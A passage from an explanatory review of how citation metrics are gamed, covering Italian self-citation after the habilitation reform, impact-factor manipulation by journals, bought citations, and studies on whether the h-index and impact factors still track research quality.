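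The rise also seems to have started in about 2010, before the government announced the new criteria in 2011. This is a less serious problem than the dates in Australia, because the figure for 2010 covers citations to papers published in 2010, whenever those citations were made. A scientist who reacted to the rules in 2012 could only cite papers that already existed, so the extra citations would show up in the figures for earlier years. Recent papers were also the best ones to cite, because the habilitation counted only the last 10 or 15 years and a newer paper would count for longer.

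Another possible explanation is that Italian scientists began to specialise more narrowly, which would leave them with fewer foreign papers to cite. Baccini and colleagues could not rule this out directly, but they considered it unlikely because the shift would have had to happen suddenly, in most fields at once, and only in Italy. Italy had the largest increase of the 11 countries in 23 of 27 fields.

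That breadth is also a weakness, because the 23 fields include the arts, humanities and social sciences, where the habilitation thresholds do not count citations. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, criticised Baccini and colleagues for including such fields and researchers outside universities, who had little reason to care about the habilitation. If inwardness rose sharply among people with nothing to gain, something other than the thresholds may have contributed. However, the database covers Italian work in the humanities and social sciences poorly, so the figures for those fields are uncertain.

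### Self-citation by individual scientists

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, responded by examining a list of about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists, including 2,303 Italians. The typical Italian on the list had about the same ratio of self-citations to citations from others as the typical French, German or Japanese scientist. D'Antuono and Ciavarella also found no increase in Italian self-citation when they compared 2017 figures with whole-career figures.

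They did find more extreme cases in Italy, where 48 scientists, or 2.08%, cited themselves more than everyone else cited them. In the other five countries, the share ranged from 0.21% in the United States to 0.56% in Japan. These Italians tended to be near the bottom of the national ranking. Even the Italian figure should be treated with caution, because the list counts a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher whose self-citations appeared to make up 92% of her citations in 2017. The true figure was below 25%, and most of the rest came from a prolific co-author.

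Highly cited scientists are also the wrong group to study for an effect of the thresholds, because most of them could pass easily. The scientists with the strongest reason to cite themselves were just below the thresholds and unlikely to appear on the list. D'Antuono and Ciavarella argued that the reform had helped Italian science, because Italy was the only one of the six countries with more scientists on the 2017 list than on the career list. But comparing one year with whole careers cannot show whether the improvement began before or after the reform.

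Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 Italian professors in fields where the citation thresholds applied, counting only professors' citations to their own papers. They compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017 because papers written in response to the rules would have started to appear in about 2013. The average number of self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 to 2.00, partly because professors had more past papers to cite. After adjusting for this and other factors, such as the number of co-authors and how specialised each professor was, the researchers estimated a rise of 9.5%.

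Self-citations increased most, by 15%, among assistant and associate professors who had not qualified in the first round. They increased by only 3.3% among associate professors who had qualified for the top rank and so had nothing further to gain from the habilitation. This difference is the best evidence that the thresholds influenced behaviour, but two other groups fit that explanation less well. Full professors increased their self-citations by 9.9%, more than the 4.2% among assistant professors who had qualified for promotion to associate but would need a second habilitation to become full professors. Full professors had to pass thresholds to sit on the committees, but that seems a weaker incentive than a promotion.

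Before the reform, researchers who later failed to qualify or did not apply cited themselves less than the others, after the same adjustments. If some of them had had a few years of unusually low self-citation, their rates would have tended to rise again even without the reform.

Abramo and colleagues summarise two smaller studies that found similar changes. Seeber and colleagues examined 866 professors in four fields and found a significant increase among those who stood to benefit most. Scarpa and colleagues found a marked increase among engineers but did not adjust for other possible causes. Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with other countries, while Abramo and colleagues compared people within Italy, so the two approaches make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Together they are good evidence that the rules changed how Italian scientists cite.

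It is harder to say how much of the change was gaming. Professors who know that citations count may take more care to credit relevant earlier work. Abramo and colleagues could measure the change for 14,259 professors. Only 22 of them had an extreme increase, and 41.1% had no increase.

### Effects on the ranking of candidates

The average effect on citation counts was probably small. In a study of Norwegian scientists that Abramo and colleagues cite, self-citations made up 11% of all citations. If the proportion is similar in Italy, a 9.5% increase in self-citations would add only about 1% to a typical professor's total, much less than the 7% suggested by the inwardness figures. Citation clubs, which Abramo and colleagues did not try to measure, could account for some of the gap, but so could causes unrelated to the habilitation.

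An average of 1% can still matter to someone just below a threshold, and a few well-placed citations can raise the h-index. The ranking gets worse only if some candidates inflate their counts more than others. Many professors did not increase their self-citations, so some honest candidates may have lost out to less scrupulous ones. Neither Baccini and colleagues nor Abramo and colleagues counted how many candidates passed only because of extra self-citations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

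Their results also don't show that the thresholds led to worse appointments than the system they replaced, which had a reputation for favouritism and rigged competitions. Abramo and D'Angelo found in 2020 that far fewer unproductive scholars won promotion after the reform. That counts in favour of the thresholds, although a rule that requires publications will almost automatically exclude people who have few. A better test would be to have independent experts judge the work of candidates who narrowly passed and narrowly failed, without seeing the citation counts.

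## How journals and citation sellers raise impact factors and citation counts

A professor who wants more citations has to cite their own papers or find other people willing to cite them. A journal editor has more options, because editors choose what to publish and can ask authors for changes before accepting a paper. The impact factor also depends on only two numbers. Suppose a journal published 100 citable items in the past two years and its contents from those years received 200 citations this year, for an impact factor of 2. It can reach 2.5 by gaining 50 citations, or by persuading the company that calculates impact factors to stop counting 20 of the 100 items as citable.

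### Which items count

Editorials and news pieces normally don't count as citable items, so they aren't in the denominator of a journal's impact factor. Citations to them still count in the numerator, so publishing them can raise the impact factor but cannot lower it.

*Deep Impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) describes how publishers negotiate over which items count. For *PLoS Medicine*, the possible impact factors ranged from 2 to about 11. The impact factor of the *FASEB Journal* rose from 0.24 in 1988 to 18.3 in 1989, when conference abstracts stopped counting towards the denominator. People rarely cite abstracts, so the old figure probably understated how often they cited the journal's full articles, and the rise was not necessarily inflation. But anyone who compared the two years would have thought that an obscure journal had become a leading one.

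*Current Biology* is a more suspicious case. The 2002 edition of the official impact factor tables counted 528 items from 2001, but the 2003 edition counted only 300 for the same year. Cell Press bought the journal between the two editions. The journal's impact factor rose from 7.0 to 11.9, although citations grew only from 7,231 to 7,551. If the denominator had stayed the same, the impact factor would have been about 7.3.

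Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. When Rockefeller University Press bought the citation data for its own journals and some competitors, the data differed from the published numbers by up to 19%.

### Reviews, editorials and coerced citations

The simplest way for an editor to raise the numerator is to write the citations personally. *Nefarious Numbers* (Arnold and Fowler, 2010) describes how the editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Gerontology A* published a review every January that focused on the two years that counted towards the impact factor. Of the 277 references in the 2004 review, 195 were to the journal itself. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) reports that more than 75% of the counted citations to *Diagnostica*'s 2001 papers came from the journal's own editorials.

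Small journals don't need many extra citations to raise their impact factors. The publisher of the *International Journal of Algebra and Computation* sent a congratulatory announcement when the journal's impact factor rose from 0.414 to 0.421. Arnold and Fowler worked out that the increase came from one additional citation to one of 145 articles.

Editors can also pressure authors into citing their journals. In a study published in 2012, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed American researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about coerced citation and received 6,672 responses. They defined it as a request for more citations to the editor's journal that names no relevant articles and does not suggest that the manuscript has left out important work. About 40% of respondents knew of the practice, and half of those had experienced it, according to The Conversation's *Unethical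 journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self Cite* (2012) reports that 86% considered it inappropriate, but 57% said they would comply.

Respondents named 175 journals. Some of these accusations may be mistaken, because the survey asked people to remember events from the previous five years and many journals had only one accuser. The evidence is stronger for the few journals that many authors named independently.

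Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, extended the first survey to 18 disciplines and found that 14.1% of about 12,000 respondents had experienced coercion. They reused some of the first survey's responses, so their result is not an independent check on it. Only about 10.5% of the academics they contacted replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. In the extreme case where nobody who ignored the survey had experienced coercion, the true figure would be about 1.5%.

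After adjustment for factors such as academic rank, the odds of coercion in marketing were nearly four times the average across disciplines, and in mathematics they were a fifth of the average. Fong and Wilhite suggest that coercion spreads within a field because editors who refuse to coerce see their journals fall behind rivals. Respondents were more likely to name high-ranked journals than low-ranked ones, although Fong and Wilhite had expected the opposite because low-ranked journals have little reputation to lose. Coercion may have helped some of the high-ranked journals reach their rank.

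Some reviewers also try to raise their own citation counts. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* describes a survey of 220 researchers at an American health institute, in which 22.7% said reviewers had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work.

### Citation stacking

The company that publishes impact factors monitors self-citation and sometimes drops journals that cite themselves too much. Citation stacking, in which a group of journals cite one another to raise their impact factors, is less risky.

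Heneberg found this pattern in three Romanian physics journals from the same publisher. Between 2009 and 2014, the impact factor of one of them, *Proceedings of the Romanian Academy, Series A*, rose from 0.088 to 1.658, and the journal moved from 46th of 50 in its category to 15th of 57. Excluding the journal's citations to itself lowers the 1.658 only to 1.429.

In 2014, the three journals together supplied between 56% and 65% of all citations to their own articles from the year before, which counted towards the impact factor. For articles from four years earlier, whose citations no longer counted, they supplied between 8% and 24%. A shared specialism or language might explain why the journals cited one another often, but not why their share was so much lower for the older articles.

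### The top journal in applied mathematics

Arnold and Fowler had used the same idea in a more detailed study of the *International Journal of Nonlinear Sciences and Numerical Simulation* (IJNSNS), which had the highest impact factor in applied mathematics every year from 2006 to 2009. In 2008 its impact factor was 8.91, compared with 3.69 for *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics* in second place and 2.80 for *SIAM Review* in third.

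Experts rated IJNSNS much lower than its impact factor would suggest. For a national research assessment, the Australian Research Council sorted journals into four tiers after consulting learned academies and many researchers. IJNSNS was in the third tier, with at least 78 applied mathematics journals above it. This mismatch does not show manipulation, because impact factors agreed poorly with the expert ratings in general. For example, 17% of bottom-tier journals had higher impact factors than the lowest fifth of top-tier journals. Arnold and Fowler therefore looked at who was citing IJNSNS.

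The journal's most frequent citer was its editor-in-chief, Ji-Huan He, with 243 citations that counted towards the 2008 impact factor. Two other members of the editorial board contributed 114 and 58, and together the three supplied 29% of the total. At each of the other two journals, none of the three most frequent citers had an editing role or supplied more than nine citations.

Many more citations came from publications that the editors controlled. One issue of *Journal of Physics: Conference Series* supplied 294, or more than 20% of the total. It contained the proceedings of a conference that Ji-Huan He had organised at his university, and he was responsible for its peer review. Papers in the issue also cited his work 353 times. Another 206 citations came from a special issue of *Topological Methods in Nonlinear Analysis* that he had edited with a colleague from the IJNSNS board. His article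 in that issue had three pages of text and 30 references, 20 of them to recent IJNSNS articles. A further 154 citations came from *Chaos, Solitons & Fractals*, whose editor-in-chief was also an editor of IJNSNS.

Altogether, sources connected to the editors supplied more than 70% of the counted citations. Without those citations, the impact factor would have been below 2.7, lower than either rival's published figure. A check for journal self-citation would have missed most of them, because only 7% of the counted citations came from IJNSNS itself.

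Arnold and Fowler then repeated the impact factor calculation for older articles, counting 2008 citations to articles from 2000 to 2005 instead of 2006 and 2007.

| | IJNSNS | *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics* | *SIAM Review* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 impact factor (articles from 2006–2007) | 8.91 | 3.69 | 2.80 |
| Same calculation for articles from 2000–2005 | 1.27 | 3.46 | 10.4 |
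| Share of 2008 citations to articles since 2000 that counted towards the impact factor | 71.5% | 16% | 8% |
| Share of counted citations from the journal itself | 7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Expert tier | Third | First | First |

This works as a held-out test because citing an article from 2003 did not raise the 2008 impact factor, so people trying to raise the figure had no reason to cite such articles, while readers who found the journal useful still had reason to. Applied mathematicians in particular often cite old work, and a typical article takes nearly ten years to collect half its citations. The other two journals show that older articles were not at a general disadvantage in 2008.

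A journal that had suddenly improved a lot in 2006 would also do worse on its older articles. That explanation is unlikely here, because the experts still placed IJNSNS in the third tier in 2010 and so many of its citations came from its own editors. The test would also stop working if evaluators began to reward citations to older articles, since editors would then have a reason to supply them.

Ranking journals by their older articles isn't definitive, either. It puts *SIAM Review* far ahead of *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics*, reversing the order of their impact factors, even though Arnold and Fowler found no sign of manipulation at either journal. The test is more useful for spotting a journal whose counted citations are out of line with the rest than for comparing two good journals.

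### The same test on thousands of journals

Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, turned this comparison into a measure that they could calculate for thousands of journals:

Bias ratio = (self-citations as a share of citations to the journal's articles from the past two years) / (self-citations as a share of citations to its articles from the five years before that)

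If a journal supplies 30% of the citations to its recent articles but only 10% of those to its older ones, the ratio of the two shares is 3. Most honest journals have a ratio somewhat above 1, partly because a researcher who reads a new article may follow it up and submit a paper citing it to the same journal.

The average ratio stayed at about 1.4 or 1.5 from 1987 to 2005 and rose to 1.68 by 2015. The share of journals with a ratio above 3 was around 2% until the early 2000s but reached 5.6% by 2015. The rise began a few years after interest in the impact factor started to grow, and it occurred in the life, physical and social sciences. Extreme ratios were most common in the life sciences, whose journals also published the most editorials about the impact factor.

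The timing fits Campbell's law, but the analysis had no comparison group of journals that had nothing to gain. The number of journals in the analysis also tripled over the period, so part of the increase may come from newly added journals with different citation practices.

As a check, Chorus and Waltman looked at 64 journals that more than one person had accused of coercion in the 2012 survey. Their average ratio was 1.93, compared with 1.54 for social science journals in general, and 34% of them were in the top tenth. But two of the ten journals with the most accusations for their size had ratios below the social science median. The measure also cannot detect stacking, because it doesn't distinguish citations from a cooperating journal from ordinary outside citations.

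### Citations for sale

Individual scientists can now buy citations. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) begins by examining whether they have a reason to. The researchers emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities and received 574 replies. Most respondents who evaluated job or promotion candidates considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who considered them got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. This free search engine counts citations in almost any document it finds online, including preprints (papers posted without peer review).

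The researchers then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for authors with a sudden jump in citations. That left 1,016 people, of whom 114 had received at least 18 citations from a single paper. The researchers compared five of the most extreme cases with a similar author each. For these five, an average of 96% of the citations from their best year were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for the similar authors. For each of the five, the researchers also read the ten papers that cited that author most often. Of these 50 papers, 18 listed the author's work in the bibliography but never cited it in the text.

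Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist at a fictional university to test how easily a Google Scholar profile could be manipulated. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news, which cited one another, and posted them on three preprint sites. Google Scholar soon listed the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, making them the 36th most cited researcher under "Fake News". One site later deleted the papers, but the citations remained.

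Ibrahim and colleagues also paid a company $300 for 50 citations to the same invented scientist. The citations appeared within 40 days in five papers, four of them in one special issue of a chemistry journal. The researchers searched that journal's other papers from the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors who seemed to have received citations in bulk.

In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) began with the sellers of citations. One of the researchers had found a nonsensical paper online that falsely listed them as an author. The paper led the team to five accounts on ResearchGate, a social network where scientists post papers, that seemed to belong to invented people. The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, many apparently written by AI. The researchers estimate that about 1,000 of these were meant to boost citations and the rest to make the accounts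 look credible.

They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, about 8 for every 100 papers. A collection of nearly 35,000 physics papers had 309 such groups, fewer than 1 per 100, and most were small. Some authors owed much of their standing on ResearchGate to the suspicious groups. One had received 224 of 436 citations from them, and another 22 of 27.

These figures are less certain than they look because the researchers' software captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, so two lists that seem identical could differ in the part it missed. An author who appears in the lists may not have paid, since sellers may include other people's work to make the lists look natural.

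*Fake publications in biomedical science* reports at least 12 cases in which paper mills, companies that produce fake papers for scientists to publish under their own names, tried to bribe editors. Besides money, they offered to cite the editor's journal in their other fake papers. Citation counts can also include references that readers cannot see. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes papers with extra references in white text, which software counts. Other references exist only in the electronic record that a publisher sends to citation databases.

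### How common manipulation is

These investigations show what kinds of manipulation are possible and how large the effect can be, but not how common manipulation is. Ibrahim and colleagues picked five of the most extreme cases from 1.6 million profiles, and Erdoğan and colleagues started from accounts they already suspected. Arnold and Fowler thought many journals were probably doing the same things as IJNSNS on a smaller scale, but they studied only IJNSNS in detail.

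To estimate how common citation manipulation is, researchers need a test they can apply to everyone, and simple tests often fail. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, suggest dividing a scientist's total citations by the square of the h-index. The average ratio is about 4, and a very low one suggests that someone has aimed citations at the papers that would raise the h-index. The invented expert on fake news had 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which gives a clearly suspicious ratio of about 1.05. But Ji-Huan He claimed more than 6,800 citations and an h-index of 39, which gives a ratio of about 4.5 and looks normal.

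The share of self-citations is hard to interpret without knowing the field. Among highly cited authors, the threshold for the top 1% by self-citation share is 24% in economics and business and 56% in mathematics and statistics.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a stricter test that scores scientists by how many of their citations come in bulk from the same papers. In a database of more than 200 million papers, they found 485 scientists who scored at least 5. Four scientists from earlier citation scandals all scored above 5, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. The test probably misses most people who buy only a few dozen citations, and a pioneer in a small field could get a high score honestly.

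The broadest estimate comes from a 2022 study by Jonathan Wren and Constantin Georgescu, which Erdoğan and colleagues summarise. It covered more than 20,000 authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and examined how often individual papers cited the same outside author many times. The pair estimated that up to about 16% of the authors may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. This is an upper estimate for one area of science, and it relies on unusual citation patterns rather than proof of wrongdoing. It also counts an author who gained a few unnecessary references the same as one who gained hundreds, so it does not measure how much manipulation changed anyone's rank.

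## Whether citation indicators stopped tracking scientific quality

Citation counts can still rank scientists fairly well despite gaming, if it inflates the counts only slightly or by similar amounts for everyone. To test whether an indicator has lost its value, researchers need to compare it with a separate measure of quality, such as awards or expert opinion, and repeat the comparison over many years. Many studies make the comparison once, but very few repeat it.

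### The h-index and scientific awards

Koltun and Hafner (2021) made the most detailed comparison over time in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. They took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and checked whether those with a higher h-index had won more awards, from Nobel Prizes to fellowships of learned societies. For each year, they counted only the papers, citations and awards up to that point.

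Their main measure, Kendall's tau, compares scientists in pairs. It is positive if the scientist with the higher h-index usually has more awards, and zero if there is no such tendency in either direction. Because three quarters of the scientists had no awards and so tied with one another, even a perfect index would score only about 0.6.

In physics, the correlation between h-index and awards stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. By then, if two physicists differed in both h-index and awards, the one with the higher h-index had more awards only about half the time. Averaged over the four fields and two citation databases, the correlation fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting which scientists would have the most awards five years later, with the correlation falling from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24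 for those made in 2014.

The timing fits Campbell's law, since Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 and administrators soon began using it. But another change in physics during that period could have had the same effect.

### Papers with thousands of authors

The highly cited physicists had an average of 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Some large collaborations list every member as an author of every paper, and the h-index gives each of them full credit for every citation. A high h-index in physics may therefore show little more than membership in a large and productive collaboration.

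Fractional credit is one way to correct for this. Koltun and Hafner's h-frac is an h-index calculated after dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors. Suppose one physicist has 100 papers, each with 3,000 authors and 300 citations, and another has 40 papers, each with two authors and 100 citations. Their h-indexes are 100 and 40. With fractional credit, the first gets 0.1 citations per paper and an h-frac of 0, while the second gets 50 citations per paper and an h-frac of 40.

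The average correlation between h-frac and awards rose from 0.28 in 1989 to 0.32 in 2019. The table shows both indices' correlations with awards in 2019.

| Field | h-index, Scopus | h-index, Google Scholar | h-frac, Scopus | h-frac, Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Computer science | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Economics | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
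| Physics | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The h-index stopped tracking awards altogether only in physics. In the other three fields, its correlation with awards averaged 0.23. Dividing credit among coauthors made little difference in economics, where author lists are still short. The Google Scholar figures for physics are less reliable because the site records only about the first 150 authors of a paper.

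Author lists can grow without anyone gaming the metric. A particle detector may take thousands of people to build and run, whether or not anyone uses the h-index. The result is still rank distortion, because the order of physicists changed for reasons that had little to do with how good each of them was.

The h-index still declined strongly when Koltun and Hafner removed everyone with an average of more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant collaborations aren't the whole explanation. Author lists have grown in ordinary research too, and some of that growth may come from people adding colleagues who did little of the work. In 1981, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that dividing the credit would discourage scientists from "coining false brownie points" in this way. We can't tell from Koltun and Hafner's data how many of the extra authors deserved authorship.

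The evidence also doesn't show that h-frac resists gaming, because hardly anyone's job has depended on it and scientists have had little reason to raise their scores. In that respect it is like a held-out test. If universities adopted it, researchers would gain by leaving deserving contributors off their papers.

### A sample chosen by citations

Koltun and Hafner's sampling method probably exaggerates the decline. They selected scientists by total citations in early 2020 and then traced their careers backwards. By 2019 everyone in the sample was highly cited, but in 1990 the same group included established professors and people who had just started publishing. The range of citation counts was therefore most restricted at the end of the period, which would weaken the correlation even if the h-index had not changed. The earlier correlations may also partly reflect age, since older scientists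 had more time to collect both citations and awards.

Selecting by citations also puts the h-index at a disadvantage in physics. A physicist could get into the sample by writing exceptionally influential papers in a small team or by belonging to a huge collaboration. The first group would tend to have more awards and the second a higher h-index. The sample also excluded physicists with few citations and no awards, who would have made the h-index look better. The h-index could therefore be useless for ranking these 1,000 physicists and still distinguish them well from everyone else. The sample puts h-frac at less of a disadvantage, because people with similar total citations can have very different fractional counts.

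Koltun and Hafner repeated the analysis with the less cited half of each field, and with scientists whose most productive years fell in the 2000s or the 2010s. H-frac still did better than the h-index, but these groups all came from the same 4,000 people.

The awards are also biased toward scientists working in the United States. More than four fifths of them came from American academies and societies, so the correlation would weaken if more of the highly cited scientists worked elsewhere, regardless of the quality of their research.

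Still, the sample is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The correlation in physics was stable for 20 years and then collapsed within nine, while the number of co-authors rose sharply. Most plausibly, changes in authorship caused most of the decline in physics, and the sample made it look worse. There is therefore little evidence that people gaming the h-index caused it. Koltun and Hafner did not examine self-citation, and they had no comparison group of scientists whose careers did not depend on the index.

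### Impact factors and the move online

The other long-running comparison concerns journals. *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations* (Lozano, Larivière and Gingras, 2012) examined more than 25 million papers in the natural and medical sciences from 1902 to 2009. It measured how closely papers' citations over two years followed their journals' impact factors. It also recalculated the impact factors to remove the boost from editorials and news pieces.

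The relationship between journals' impact factors and their papers' citations grew stronger for most of the 20th century and weaker after about 1990. The share of the most cited 5% of papers that appeared outside the 5% of journals with the highest impact factors rose from about 55% in 1990 to 62% in 2009.

Lozano and his co-authors attribute the change to online access. When scientists read printed journals, they were more likely to come across a paper if it was in a widely available journal. Once they could search databases, they could find a relevant paper wherever it appeared. If this explanation is right, the relationship should have weakened first in fields that moved online early. It did seem to weaken slightly earlier in physics than in the social sciences, but the size of the decline did not differ significantly between the two. The physics decline also seems to have begun in the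 late 1980s, before the field's main online archive opened in 1991.

Lozano and colleagues' data cannot separate the effect of online access from that of pursuing high impact factors, because both began to spread at about the same time. They note that interest in the impact factor rose sharply in the early 1990s, when citation data became available electronically. Separating the two effects would have required journals that went online while their editors and authors ignored impact factors, or journals that stayed print-only while their editors and authors pursued high ones.

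Chasing impact factors might not even weaken the correlation between a journal's impact factor and its papers' citation counts. If authors send their best papers to the journals with the highest impact factors, the correlation should get stronger. Coerced citations usually go to a journal's recent papers, so they raise those papers' citation counts along with the impact factor. The editors of IJNSNS, the applied mathematics journal with the suspicious citations, could have strengthened the correlation by spreading those citations evenly over the journal's papers.

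The same three researchers looked at individual journals in *Are elite journals declining?* (2013). *Nature* published about 7% of the most cited 1% of papers around 1990 but only about 4% in 2010. Over the same period, scientists created many new journals and published far more papers. Relative to its size, *Nature* did slightly better, going from about 40 times as many top-cited papers as expected by chance to about 50 times as many. The figures for *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were similar. *PNAS* declined on this measure, from just over 20 times to about 10.

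Citation counts have also inflated. In 2010 a paper needed about twice as many citations to reach the top 1% as it would have 30 or 40 years earlier, because scientists were publishing more papers with longer reference lists. Comparing raw citation counts across generations is therefore misleading, but inflation does not by itself change anyone's rank among contemporaries.

In *Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics*, Arabi, Ni and Hutchins (2025) examined the publications of 50,422 biomedical researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They counted a paper as highly cited if, after adjustment for field and year, it had more citations than the median paper in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Most of the highly cited papers had appeared in journals with lower impact factors. About 65% of the researchers had a larger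 share of highly cited papers than of papers in the high-impact journals, and fewer than 5% had a smaller share. Two committees could therefore rank the same candidates very differently if one used impact factors and the other used citations. Because the study judged papers by their citations, it does not show which committee would choose better scientists.

### Shorter papers and longer reference lists

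Scientists have also changed how they write papers. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, assembled data on more than 120 million papers and did much of their analysis on about 22 million with at least five references. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The average length fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who began publishing in 1950 produced an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who began in 2000. The share of papers containing a self-citation rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014.

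Fire and Guestrin see the inflation of publication and citation counts as an example of Goodhart's law. Splitting work into shorter papers and sharing authorship both raise a researcher's publication count. Longer reference lists raise citation counts throughout science, and papers with more references also tend to receive more citations, with a correlation of 0.48.

The evidence only partly fits that story. Longer papers tend to receive slightly more citations, so authors who mainly wanted citations should have made their papers longer. Titles and author lists were growing long before universities used citation counts. Self-citations can rise simply because scientists have more past papers to cite. Fire and Guestrin also report that about 80% of papers in the journal *Cell* in 2016 had at least one author who had published there before, up from less than 40% in 1980. But a paper with more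 authors is more likely to include a returning author, even if editors don't favour them.

A bigger problem is that Fire and Guestrin had no outside measure of quality. Their data show that a publication or a citation now means something different from what it did in 1950, so the raw counts have inflated. But without such a measure, they could not test whether the scientists with the highest counts are now less likely to be the best.

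### Citations and expert scores

Expert judgements of individual papers are a more direct measure of quality. The largest set comes from the Research Excellence Framework, which the United Kingdom uses to distribute about £2 billion of university research funding a year. More than 1,000 experts take part, scoring submissions from one star to four for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared provisional scores from the 2021 exercise with citations for 87,739 articles, adjusting the citation counts for field and year.

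More-cited articles tended to have higher scores in all 34 subject groups. The correlations ranged from close to zero in some of the arts and humanities to 0.57 in chemistry, and most fell between 0.1 and 0.5. They were strongest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. In the normal model used earlier, citations would rank 67% of pairs in the right order at a correlation of 0.5, and 53% at a correlation of 0.1.

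Even very high citation counts did not guarantee quality. In every subject group, at least one of the 25 most cited articles received fewer than four stars, the top score. In most groups, an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to fall short of four stars.

These correlations could be too low or too high. Researchers submitted what they considered their best work, and 84% of the articles received three or four stars, so range restriction probably hides part of the relationship. Experts also disagree with each other, and if half of the variation in their scores came from disagreement, even a perfect indicator of quality would have a correlation of only 0.71 with those scores. The correlations could be too high because 11 of the panels could consult citation data when two experts disagreed, which would push scores and citations closer together.

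In *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (2022), the same team found correlations of 0.11 to 0.43 between an article's expert score and its journal's average citation rate across 27 broad fields. For an article's own citations, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. The journal's average was therefore roughly as informative as the article's own citations, which is surprising given Garfield's warning against judging a paper by its journal. Journals may select strong papers well, but the journal's name may also have influenced the experts.

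Neither study shows whether citations used to be a better guide. The nearest thing to an earlier measurement is an official analysis of the 2014 exercise, which used articles from 2008. Thelwall and colleagues report that its correlations were 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, compared with no more than 0.57 in either subject in 2021. The lower 2021 figures don't establish a decline, because the earlier analysis counted an article more than once if several universities submitted it. Such articles tend to be both better and more cited, which would have raised the correlations. Researchers can't redo the 2021 comparison with matching methods, because officials had to delete the individual scores for legal reasons.

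### Statistical errors and failed replications

Citations look like a much worse measure of quality when quality is judged by whether a paper's statistics are sound. In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) studied 45,144 psychology and brain science articles, using results from a program that recalculates published statistics and flags inconsistencies. About one in eight articles had at least one error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These articles averaged slightly more citations than the others (52.1 compared with 46.8). After accounting for factors such as publication year and research area, Dougherty and Horne found essentially no relationship between citations and the error rate.

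The error rate fell from about 4 per 100 statistical tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 in those with the highest. Nearly all of this drop came between impact factors of 0 and 2, so above 2 the impact factor barely predicted the error rate.

The evidence in higher-impact journals was slightly weaker. For each significant result, Dougherty and Horne estimated the probability that the effect was real, starting from even odds. This probability fell from about 0.90 at the lowest impact factors to 0.87 at the highest, a difference too small to matter in practice.

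Dougherty and Horne also looked at 190 attempts to replicate published findings, 80 of which succeeded. Findings from higher-impact journals seemed less likely to replicate, but the evidence was inconclusive. They detected no relationship between how often a paper was cited and whether its findings replicated. The replicated studies were not a representative sample of psychology, and the impact factors were from 2017, even for papers published decades earlier.

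Dougherty and Horne use Goodhart's law to interpret their results, but they did not test whether the relationships had weakened over time. They acknowledge that there is no evidence that citation counts and impact factors were ever good proxies for quality. If these indicators were always weak guides to statistical rigour, rewarding scientists for them did not cause that weakness, though it could still have harmed research by drawing effort away from rigour.

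### Why the yardstick matters

Citations agree moderately well with British experts' scores in some sciences and hardly at all with replication results. These findings are compatible because the experts scored originality and significance as well as rigour, and they judged articles from all academic fields, while Dougherty and Horne studied only psychology and brain science. A paper can deserve a high score for originality and still be wrong. In a subset of 100 replicated studies, higher-impact journals tended to publish slightly more surprising findings, and surprising findings seemed less likely to replicate.

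Awards have the same problem. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that Nobel Prizes tend to go to work that lays the foundations for later research, while other major awards in biology are more likely to go to work that extends existing knowledge. An indicator could therefore look better or worse depending on which awards the researchers counted. Koltun and Hafner gave a Nobel Prize the same weight as a fellowship in their main analysis, but their conclusions held when they gave rarer awards ten times the weight.

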